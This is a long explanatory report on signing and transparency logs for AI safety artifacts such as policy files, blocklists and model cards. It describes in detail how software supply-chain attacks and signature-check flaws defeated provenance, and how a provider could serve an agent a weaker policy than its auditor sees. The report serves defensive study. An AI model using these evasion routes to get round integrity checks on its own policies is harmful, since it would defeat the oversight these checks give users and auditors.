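A signature on a model card can cover the file or the claims in it, and the difference matters for automated checks. IBM's command skips only two Git-related items, so it should also cover the README file that serves as the model card on Hugging Face. A reader can then be confident that IBM issued that text along with those weights. But a harness can do little with this automatically, because the score it might need to check is somewhere in a page of prose. If the signed statement had the score in a labelled field, the harness could refuse any model that scored below a threshold.

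In April 2025, Red Hat described the format as flexible enough to hold model-card information. In October, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still described storing that information in the statement as an idea for "the future". Meiklejohn and colleagues have also explored using Sigstore to let publishers prove properties of the datasets they train on, which would go further than signing the files.

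A publisher could sign a policy file with Cosign today, and a harness could refuse any policy not signed under the expected name. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the project's early prototype of such a check for models. It verifies a model's signature before a program on a company's servers may load the model.

A frontier laboratory's system card, the long safety report that accompanies a new model, would be an obvious candidate for signing. An Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical steering committee. But the adopters that CoSAI and OpenSSF present are NVIDIA and Kaggle. Neither CoSAI nor OpenSSF gives an example of a frontier laboratory signing a system card or a policy document, so it is uncertain whether any laboratory does.

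## How a valid signature can mislead: stolen identities, faulty checks and weakened mathematics

Even if a frontier laboratory signed every policy and system card it published, a valid signature would be good evidence only if the signer had the right to use the signing identity, the program that checked the signature worked correctly, and nobody could compute a matching signature without the private key. In 2026, attackers signed malware with a stolen identity, a security company found that Sigstore accepted a key it should have rejected, and AI agents made one old kind of signature easier to forge.

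### The right workflow running the wrong code

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 JavaScript packages on npm within six minutes. The packages belong to TanStack, an open-source project for web developers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) takes these figures from the project's own account. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, the malware steals credentials. The attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

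TanStack had taken the precautions security advisers recommend. According to Endor Labs, a security vendor, every maintainer's account required a second login step, the project published with short-lived tokens instead of stored passwords, and every release had signed provenance. The malicious versions also had valid signed provenance.

SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance format, traces the attack to three weaknesses. TanStack had configured a GitHub workflow to run outside contributors' code with the project's privileges. The attackers' code altered a cache of downloaded packages that GitHub let different workflows share. When TanStack's release workflow later used the cache, the attackers' code ran inside it and took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory. With that token, the attackers could get a certificate from Fulcio in the workflow's name.

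The provenance therefore contained no false statement. TanStack's release workflow was running on GitHub's machines when the packages were published. A customer who compared the signer with the expected repository and workflow, as Sigstore advises, would have found a match.

| What a customer could check | Result for the malicious TanStack packages |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificate | Valid |
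| Build service | GitHub's hosted machines, as expected |
| Repository | TanStack/router, as expected |
| Workflow and branch | The release workflow on the main branch, as expected |
| Outcome of the workflow run | Failed, in both runs that published packages |
| Independent rebuild from the same source | Would differ, if the build is reproducible |

The best clue to the attack was that the packages came from failed workflow runs. TanStack's tests had caught a problem and stopped the workflow, but the attackers had already used the token to publish. Standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. It also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce provenance that looks right.

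Several reports wrongly said the packages met "SLSA Build Level 3", which made the framework look worse than it deserved. Provenance on npm reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted service to run the build and authenticate the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that no build can access the signing credentials or plant files in a cache that another build uses. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but the Level 3 rules do forbid the kind of shared cache that the attackers used.

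On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so customers still have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Isolating the build also doesn't prevent it from packaging malicious source code.

The same attack on a blocklist would probably be harder to notice. Malware in a program has to do something, which can be detected, and TanStack's tests caught a problem during the runs. A version 43 with one domain missing would look like a normal blocklist and would come from the right workflow with a valid signature.

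*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked a later attack than TanStack's to an npm package with valid provenance. Such attacks also harm companies further down the supply chain. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the TanStack attack hit it on May 11, though investigators from the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code Grafana delivers to users.

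### A repository name that changed hands

The TanStack attackers had to steal a token. A flaw in npm made even that unnecessary for some packages.

Trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, lets a project publish without a stored password. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token. npm exchanges this token for permission to publish, which expires after a few minutes.

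npm recorded the repository by its name, made up of the owner's name and the project's. But a maintainer can rename, move or delete a repository, and the old name may then become available to anyone. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, which stays the same through renames and transfers, and includes it in the token. npm ignored the number, so it would accept a stranger who had taken over the name.

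Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way, with a combined total of over 10 million downloads, and confirmed the flaw on a package of their own. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful release from the named repository. The exposed packages were therefore those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it from that repository. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, told Zorz that nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the flaw.

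A package hijacked this way would also have valid provenance. The provenance would point to the stranger's repository, but that repository has the name customers expect, so a check that compared only names would presumably pass. A harness that accepts any blocklist signed from a particular repository name relies, as npm did, on the name always belonging to the same owner.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on July 8 and did not answer six later messages. GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz points out that GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also applies to configurations that projects had used before the change.

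Agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install software without a person looking at each package. In *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, Adebayo (2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. That is evidence that agents use such packages, but it doesn't show that any of them did harm, because an exposed package has not necessarily been hijacked.

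### What provenance is still good for

Defenders of provenance accept that it didn't stop these attacks but argue that it still makes attacks harder to carry out and quicker to investigate. In the Ultralytics attack described in the previous section, investigators could separate two batches of malicious releases because only one had provenance. At TanStack, the provenance identified the workflow that had produced the malicious packages. An investigator could start with that workflow's runs, find that they had failed, and set aside the possibility that somebody had used a stolen password to upload the packages from a laptop.

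Provenance also stops some attackers completely. According to SLSA, someone who registers an impostor package can't produce provenance from the genuine project's repository. To get provenance in TanStack's name, attackers had to get inside its build process. npm's flaw weakened this protection because it let an outsider own a repository with the right name.

SLSA has a separate set of signed statements about source code, which record, for example, whether a project enforced its review rules for each change. These would have done little at TanStack, because the malicious code came in through the cache and never became part of the project's source. An independent rebuild of the packages would have helped more, because another party's machines would not have shared the altered cache and would have produced clean copies.

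All this helps an auditor trace a missing blocklist entry months later, but it helps an agent much less, because the agent acts on the blocklist within seconds.

### A signature that matched every file

Sigstore's checks worked as designed in the TanStack attack, but on December 3, 2026, Chainguard, a company that sells vetted open-source software, disclosed a case in which they did not. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes how an attacker who stole a single login token could have kept signing files in the victim's name indefinitely, although the certificate should have stopped working after 10 minutes.

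The flaw concerns Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. An Ed25519 public key is a point on a curve, and points on this curve can be added together. One of them, the identity point, behaves like the number zero. To check a signature, a program multiplies the public key by a number computed from the message. If the public key is the identity point, the result is the same for every message, just as zero times anything is zero, so one fixed 64-byte signature passes the check for every possible file. No properly generated key has this value, but Sigstore accepted it as valid.

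This undermined the evidence of a file's age. Sigstore's timestamps show that a signature existed while its certificate was valid. They also date the file, but only if the signature matches no other file. Under the degenerate key, a signature with an accurate timestamp from last year would also match a blocklist written this morning.

Chainguard reported the problem on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for its Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, followed on December 3. A harness that includes its own copy of a Sigstore library gets the fix only when its maker updates that copy, and until then it may report a forged policy file as correctly signed.

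Chainguard argues that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken by itself, so tools that test one project at a time would miss the flaw created by combining them. Its tool uses AI models to probe running software, tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in a fresh isolated machine and passes the confirmed ones to human engineers. The company sells this tool and so has an incentive to praise it, but the maintainers' same-day fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real.

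Sigstore had also fixed a flaw earlier in the year. Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient verification of data authenticity in Fulcio* (2026), published in May, describes a high-severity flaw in how Fulcio looks up an identity provider's public keys. Fulcio did not properly restrict redirects to other servers during the lookup, so the keys could come from somewhere other than the identity provider. The entry lists no public exploit.

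### Private keys of eight bits

A correct program and sound mathematics don't help if the signer's private key is easy to guess. In October 2026, engineers discovered that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had eight certificates with private keys only 3 to 8 bits long. In *Compromised TLS Certificates*, Schneier (2026) quotes a report that a normal key of this type has about 384 bits, enough for a 116-digit number. The eight keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

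Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all of the private keys. Anyone who knows a certificate authority's private key can issue certificates in other people's names, and any program that trusts the authority will accept them. The cause was still unclear in October. An engineer quoted by Schneier found it "bonkers that no one noticed" and suspected that example code had accidentally gone into real use.

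A signature check establishes that the signer had the private key, but it doesn't test whether anyone else could have worked it out. A customer who accepts a policy file because it has a company certificate is therefore also relying on the certificate authority to have generated its keys carefully.

### How far AI has weakened the mathematics

Signature schemes depend on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the public key contains a very large number that the signer made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key. Nobody has proved that there is no fast way to find them. People trust RSA because mathematicians have looked for such a method for decades without success. People are now using AI models to look for one too.

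In November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with human cryptographers, found ways to forge a signature for a 1,024-bit RSA key and to factor the key with less computation than before (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Factoring gives the attacker the private key itself. Keys of this size survive mainly in old systems. The results are a good reason for a harness to reject a policy signed with a 1,024-bit key, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

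Anthropic's results of November 30 concern the intended replacements for RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve schemes that most other signatures use. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum schemes, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. They include ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

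An internal research version of Claude found the results, which Anthropic published in four papers with computer-checked proofs. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice schemes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, saw the work before publication. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel calculated the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. By comparison, finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash takes 2^128 guesses, which is already out of reach.

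The panel also found that the papers give conventional computers no new way to break the widely used lattice schemes. It expects researchers to make the quantum attack more efficient, but considers it an open question whether the attack could ever become practical. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum schemes, use the highest security level their systems support, and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that one discovery can't break them all. Anthropic says the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind that both standards use.

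Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued a vaguer and more worrying statement, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use but posed no immediate, widespread threat to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several methods not approved for government use, including some widely used to sign software. The NSA's guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened those methods, so they may not be the ones the discoveries affect.

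Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that companies should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can repair the affected schemes. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies also confirmed that the agencies were referring to these discoveries.

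The companies have not named the affected schemes or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries make signatures easier to forge, or by how much. A customer with a signed policy file has to trust the companies' claim that the danger is not immediate. This is awkward for anyone who adopted signatures to avoid relying on a provider's word, especially when one of the two companies also serves the policy. Still, both companies are telling customers to replace the older schemes, which cryptographers already recommended because of quantum computers.

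### What happens to old signatures

A weakness discovered in a signature scheme also affects files signed years earlier. Suppose a provider signed an evaluation result in 2024, and in 2028 somebody learns how to compute the scheme's private keys from its public ones. The 2024 signature still passes every check, but so does a signature forged in 2028 for a higher score. An auditor can't tell from the signatures alone which is genuine, and needs separate evidence that the genuine one existed before the scheme failed.

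A signature check remains good if it was made before anyone discovered how to break the signature scheme. A harness that verified a file in 2024 and saved its hash can use that hash to recognise the same file in 2028, provided the hash function is still secure. Encryption is different because an attacker can store an encrypted message today and read it once the scheme fails. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Because of this difference, signatures have been the less urgent problem.

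Sigstore's throwaway keys offer limited protection against a weakened signature scheme. The signer deletes the private key, but the public key stays in the certificate, where anyone can see it. If an attacker could compute the private key from the public key, deleting it would not help. The remaining protection would be the timestamp, since an honest timestamp authority would not give a new signature an old date. But the timestamp is itself signed, so if the authority used the weakened scheme, the attacker could forge the date too.

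A publisher can protect old files by signing them again with a stronger scheme, but must do so while the old signatures can still be trusted. A signature added later shows only what the publisher now says about an old file.

Safety artifacts differ widely in how long their signatures need to remain reliable. If a blocklist changes every day, last year's signature is of little use. But an auditor or a court may need to verify an evaluation result, or the policy that applied when an agent caused damage, many years later.

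### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Much of the web's encryption has already moved to post-quantum methods. According to Martin, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network company, now uses one such method, ML-KEM, typically together with an older one. This keeps a policy file secret in transit, but the certificate that identifies the server still uses an older kind of signature.

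Post-quantum signatures have been slower to arrive, partly because they are large. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, and a browser has to check several signatures each time it opens a secure connection. Browser makers have settled on a new format, Merkle Tree Certificates, to reduce this overhead. A certificate authority signs a batch of certificates at once, and each website provides a short series of hashes to prove that its certificate is in the batch. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) describes the format as a merger of ordinary certificates with Certificate Transparency, the web's system of public certificate logs.

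In February 2026, Google planned to have these certificates in production by roughly the end of 2027. But its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, says it is now working with certificate authorities to make them available "very early next year". Most other major browsers have also announced support.

From March 15, 2027, Chrome also intends to reject any certificate authority key that uses ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve scheme, and to show a full-page warning on websites that still depend on one. This is an interim measure, since the replacement certificates don't have to be post-quantum. Ristić expects that some websites will need up to four certificates for a while, two for older programs and two in the new format, and that operators will have to automate the work.

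A harness that downloads policy files uses its own networking software, not Chrome's, and that software needs similar changes before these plans protect it. The plans also cover only the connection, while a blocklist signed through Sigstore involves separate signatures from the signer, Fulcio, the timestamp authority and Rekor. If Fulcio kept a weakened key, an attacker could forge a certificate in the publisher's name and then sign the file with the strongest scheme available.

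Publishers can't complete the move to post-quantum signatures alone. Adding one to a policy file doesn't protect a customer whose harness still accepts the old signature by itself, because an attacker who can forge the old signature would leave the new one out. Chrome's plan for P-256 sets a date after which the browser refuses the old keys. A harness needs such a date too, but setting it too early would lock out every publisher that hasn't finished switching.

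According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order that President Trump signed in June requires the most important systems to use post-quantum signatures by 2031, a year after the deadline for encryption keys. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems sooner, by the first half of 2027, and critical ones before that. Their statement doesn't list those systems, so it is unclear whether they include the signatures on the policies that Codex saves to disk.

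## Whether everyone sees the same file: transparency logs

A provider could sign a strict policy file for an auditor and a laxer one for a customer's agent. Checking the signatures would not reveal the difference, because the provider signed both files with its own key. The auditor and the customer could compare hashes if they knew of each other, but this is impractical when a large provider has thousands of customers. A transparency log gives all of them one public record to compare their copies with.

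### DigiNotar and the web's certificate logs

The web had a similar problem with certificates. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The signatures were valid, so the certificates passed the signature checks of browsers that trusted DigiNotar. The owners of the affected websites had no public list to check for certificates they had never requested. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs meant to list every certificate that authorities issue.

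The Certificate Transparency project describes how a certificate gets into the logs:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and produces a draft certificate, which browsers will not accept.
2. The authority sends the draft to several logs, which different organisations run.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours.
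4. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it. It needs the draft because a log must see a certificate before issuing a timestamp, and the certificate has to contain that timestamp.
5. The website shows the certificate to browsers. Chrome and Safari require timestamps from at least two logs.

Monitors, which are services that read every log, can then tell the website's owner about any new certificate for the domain.

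### A Merkle tree with eight entries

An auditor who reads a log on Monday needs to know on Friday that nobody has since removed an entry. Logs use a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it, so the auditor can check this without downloading the whole log again. A single hash of the whole log would require a full download for every check. In this example, the numbers at the bottom are eight log entries, and each label is a hash covering the entries beneath it.

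```
                root (1–8)
             /             \
          1–4               5–8
         /   \             /   \
      1–2     3–4       5–6     7–8
      / \     / \       / \     / \
     1   2   3   4     5   6   7   8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines the hash of an entry d as H(0x00 || d), where || joins bytes end to end, and the hash of a pair as H(0x01 || left || right). The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator signs the top hash, called the root, together with the number of entries, and publishes the result as a signed tree head.

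An inclusion proof shows that the tree contains a particular entry. Suppose entry 6 is version 42 of a blocklist. The harness hashes its own copy, and the log supplies the hashes for entry 5, entries 7–8 and entries 1–4. The harness combines its own hash with the hash for entry 5 to get the hash for 5–6, combines that with the hash for 7–8 to get the hash for 5–8, and combines that with the hash for 1–4 to get the root. If the result equals the signed root, the log contains exactly the blocklist that the harness has. The harness doesn't need to download the other seven entries.

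Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. The proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. With SHA-256, those 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, which combined the hash for entries 1–4 with the hash for 5–6. The log now has eight entries and supplies the hashes for 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor combines the first two hashes and should get the saved root. The auditor then combines the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, combines the hash for 1–4 with the result, and should get the new root. Both calculations use the same hashes for the first six entries, so if both roots match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered those entries. For a log of a billion entries, this proof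 needs at most 31 hashes.

### What becomes detectable

A provider can still sign two policies when policies are logged. But a harness that requires an inclusion proof will refuse the lax policy unless the provider logs it, and an auditor can find it once it is in the log. This works only if the harness checks the proof and somebody reads the log.

A log also gives an incomplete blocklist or a false test score the same kind of proof as a complete list or a true score. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not themselves prevent bad certificates. They leave the response to others, who might ask the authority to revoke the certificate or ask browser makers to drop the authority. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021), written by the operator of a monitoring service, credits the logs with exposing several untrustworthy authorities that browsers then stopped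 trusting. It is less clear who could impose a comparable penalty on a provider that served two policies.

Timing is a bigger problem for agents than for browsers. A signed timestamp is only the log operator's promise to add the entry, which may take a day. Anyone who has the timestamp, such as an auditor, can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence of the broken promise. But an agent acts on its policy within seconds, so a harness that accepted a timestamp alone could let it act on a file before any monitor could see it.

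### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, one for the auditor and one for the agent. Each tree would have its own signed heads and produce valid inclusion and consistency proofs. The original problem would return, with the operator in the provider's place. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedies outside their specification.

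One proposed remedy is gossip, in which users exchange the tree heads they have received. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator has published two versions of the log, because an append-only log has only one root at each size. Gossip works only if people keep the heads. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that without a record of earlier heads, an operator could alter an entry and recalculate the entire tree, and users would have nothing to compare the new version against. The site recommends that operators share their heads widely and that users save copies.

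Witnesses spare the user that work. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it approved and countersigns a new one only after checking that the two are consistent. A user who requires a witness's signature will reject a second tree unless the witness has also approved it. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft specification, applies this idea to the certificate format that browser makers chose to reduce the overhead of post-quantum signatures. Each authority keeps a log of everything it issues, and a certificate includes signatures from other parties that verify the log. A witness that checks only consistency doesn't judge the entries, so somebody still has to check them for a weakened policy. If the witnesses belong to the same company as the log, their signatures add little assurance.

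Today's browsers rely mainly on requiring more than one log. In 2021, according to Ayer, Chrome and Apple required each certificate to have timestamps from two to five logs, depending on how long the certificate would last. Each log had to be approved when it issued its timestamp, and at least one had to still be approved when the browser checked. An attacker would therefore need the help of several logs to keep a certificate hidden. Firefox and Edge now enforce logging too. But *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* explains that Chrome, Firefox and Edge all stop enforcing it once the browser is 70 days out of date. Otherwise, an old browser that didn't recognise newly approved logs would reject good certificates. Users who don't update lose the protection, perhaps without knowing it, and so could an agent on a neglected server if its harness followed the same rule.

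### A flipped bit and an exposed key

On June 30, 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log that DigiCert ran. The calculated root did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the difference to entry 65,562,066, where a single bit of the hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. In his original message to an industry mailing list, the correct hash begins with "ty69" and the one in the tree with "ti69".

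DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding an entry that matched the wrong hash would have required breaking SHA-256, and signing a corrected root would have produced two signed roots for the same log size, which monitors treat as evidence of tampering. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Seven logs had failed before, but none of those failures affected web users, because certificates also had timestamps from other logs.

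The Yeti failure is good evidence that monitors can detect very small changes, but it also shows that the system has little tolerance for accidents. If a provider's only log of policy files suffered the same fault, the provider would have to start a new log, and its customers' harnesses would need instructions on what to accept in the meantime.

A log's signing key is another weak point. In May 2020, DigiCert discovered that an attacker had got into the system that managed its CT2 log, through a software flaw that let strangers send it commands. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, reported for DigiCert that the attacker probably hadn't taken the log's key, but the company couldn't prove this and so assumed the key had been taken. In its public statement, DigiCert (2020) said only that the key "may have been exposed". Anyone with the key could have signed timestamps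 for certificates that never appeared in the log.

*Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) describes Chrome's response. Chrome cannot tell whether a log's misbehaviour is accidental or deliberate, so it treats nearly every incident as deliberate. It retired CT2 but kept counting CT2's timestamps already in certificates towards the total each certificate needs. Every affected certificate also had a timestamp from at least one other approved log, so none stopped working. Removing CT2 from Chrome altogether would have made millions of certificates fail.

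The retirement also produced an apparently accidental split view. In replies to O'Brien, an engineer at the Swedish bank Klarna reported that two Google servers were giving out different data about the retired log. O'Brien passed this to the team that maintains Google's list of approved logs, and a week later the team was still working on a full fix. A harness that refused to run whenever two sources disagreed would sometimes stop for reasons like this.

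Logs can also lose their contents. When a database for the Yeti log failed in September 2022, Rowley (2022), in *Yeti CT log database issue*, called it "totally dead" and said there were too many records for that year to make recovery practical. An auditor who may need a policy's text years later should therefore keep a copy or know of a monitor that does.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

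Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Millions of devices use the Cloudflare service at that address to look up domain names. Fina entered the certificates in the public logs, where anyone could have found them, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out.

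Few companies are better prepared than Cloudflare to catch unexpected certificates. It runs its own certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about such certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. The alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its own domains. When people reported the certificates through its vulnerability programme on September 2 and 3, staff misjudged both reports. The company acted after a post on a public mailing list.

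Fina said the certificates came from an internal test in which somebody had entered the wrong addresses. It also said it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, but the other three remained valid until September 4. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android do not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did.

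Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up domain names don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left these certificates unlogged and any such program that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

The logs worked as intended here, but that made no practical difference for a year and a half. A log protects very little unless someone monitors it attentively. Safety artifacts could be harder to monitor than certificates. The owner of a domain knows which certificates they requested and has a strong reason to object to any others. A publisher can likewise spot the extra log entry if somebody steals its key and signs a false blocklist. But if the publisher itself is dishonest, the party that best knows which files should exist is the one under suspicion. Outsiders can still look for simple warning signs, such as two different files labeled version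 42.

### Go's checksum database

Go, whose package manager did best in Ryan's tests, has the closest working equivalent to a log of safety artifacts. Its checksum database is a transparency log of the hashes of all publicly available Go packages. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019), which sets out the design, defines a correct download only as the same code that everyone else gets for that version. The definition does not cover who wrote the code or whether it is safe. It applies to authors too, so they cannot change a version after publishing it.

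For each new package, the database returns the expected hash, its position in the log and a signed tree head. According to the Go Blog, the `go` command checks an inclusion proof and a consistency proof before it adds the hash to the project's own list. In Cox and Valsorda's design, the command also keeps the latest tree head it has seen, which is not deleted when a user clears saved downloads in the ordinary way. If a later head contradicts the saved one, the build stops with an error.

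The build also stops if the database doesn't respond. Otherwise, an attacker could block access to the database and then serve any code. This policy, called failing closed, also stops legitimate builds whenever the service is unavailable or a developer forgets to exempt a private package.

Cox and Valsorda considered simpler designs. A single server could sign a certificate for each package version, but an attacker who took it over could sign a malicious version for one chosen victim, who would have no easy way to notice. Three or five servers could vote, but this would cost considerably more and still not expose an attacker who quietly took over a majority. With a log, an attacker who controls the database has to put the malicious hash in the public tree, where auditors can see it, or maintain a separate tree for the victim. The attacker must then always serve the separate tree to the victim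 and never to anyone else, or the saved heads will conflict and prove that the server was compromised.

Other organisations make this harder by running proxy servers that pass on the database's answers. A developer who uses Google's database through another organisation's proxy can be deceived only if an attacker compromises both. Developers can also use the proxies for gossip, by fetching the latest tree head from a different proxy and checking that it is consistent with the one they have. The database sends hashes in fixed blocks, so a request reveals little about which tree head the user already has, which makes it harder for a dishonest server to recognise the user it is targeting.

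If a blocklist were logged this way and one agent received a different version 42 from everyone else, the file's hash would not match the one in the log, and the harness would stop. But the log can't detect a file that was already malicious when it was first recorded. When somebody requests a Go package version that isn't in the database, the database fetches it and records its hash. If an attacker has already replaced the file by then, every user will get the same malicious code, with a valid proof.

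Another limit is that looking up a package in the database reveals the package's name to Google, so companies have to exclude their private code from the check.

### SCITT: a log for any signed statement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how SCITT can log signed statements about any kind of file. The paper's examples come from software, but the statements it lists include audit reports and policy definitions.

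An issuer signs a statement about a file and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed proof of registration (a "receipt" in SCITT). The issuer can attach the proof to the statement, and anyone who trusts the service's key can verify the proof without contacting the service. In the worked example, the log has eight entries and the proof for the last one contains three hashes.

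Without admission rules, a log would fill up with junk, which is why certificate logs accept only certificates from authorities they recognise. A SCITT service must also log its rules and any changes to them, so an auditor can check whether it applied the rules in force at the time.

SCITT handles confidential files better than Go's database does. An issuer can sign and register a hash of a file while keeping the file itself private. The timing of the entries may still reveal when the issuer signs new files, as it does in Sigstore's public log.

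Birkholz and colleagues require that everyone with access to a log sees the same entries in the same order. They let each service choose a structure that achieves this, and their document doesn't cover the security review of particular structures or how participants notify one another of changes. A customer who learned that a provider uses SCITT would therefore still not know who is watching for split views. The design makes dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't stop them from registering false statements. Several issuers can also register contradictory statements about one file, and readers have to decide which to believe.

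The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level on the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. The IETF working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, lists a companion document on how programs communicate with these services as still in its first edit before publication. Microsoft documents a signing transparency service that uses a proof format from the same working group. Its instructions require the customer's software to recompute the root from the proof, because accepting the service's own value would leave the proof unchecked.

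### Catching changes to laboratories' safety documents

Outsiders now detect changes to AI companies' safety documents mostly by reading them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to the major companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that recent legislation gives these voluntary frameworks legal weight but leaves the companies to write them and verify their own compliance. Once a company can face consequences for breaking its framework, it matters exactly which text applied on a given day.

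Careful readers can discover a great deal without cryptography. In July 2026, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached certain danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A log would have added little to that finding, because it depends on interpreting the commitments.

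Unannounced edits are a better reason to use a transparency log. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025 without mentioning it in the document's list of changes. The wiki is a secondary source, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI, but it illustrates how a company can leave edits out of its own list of changes.

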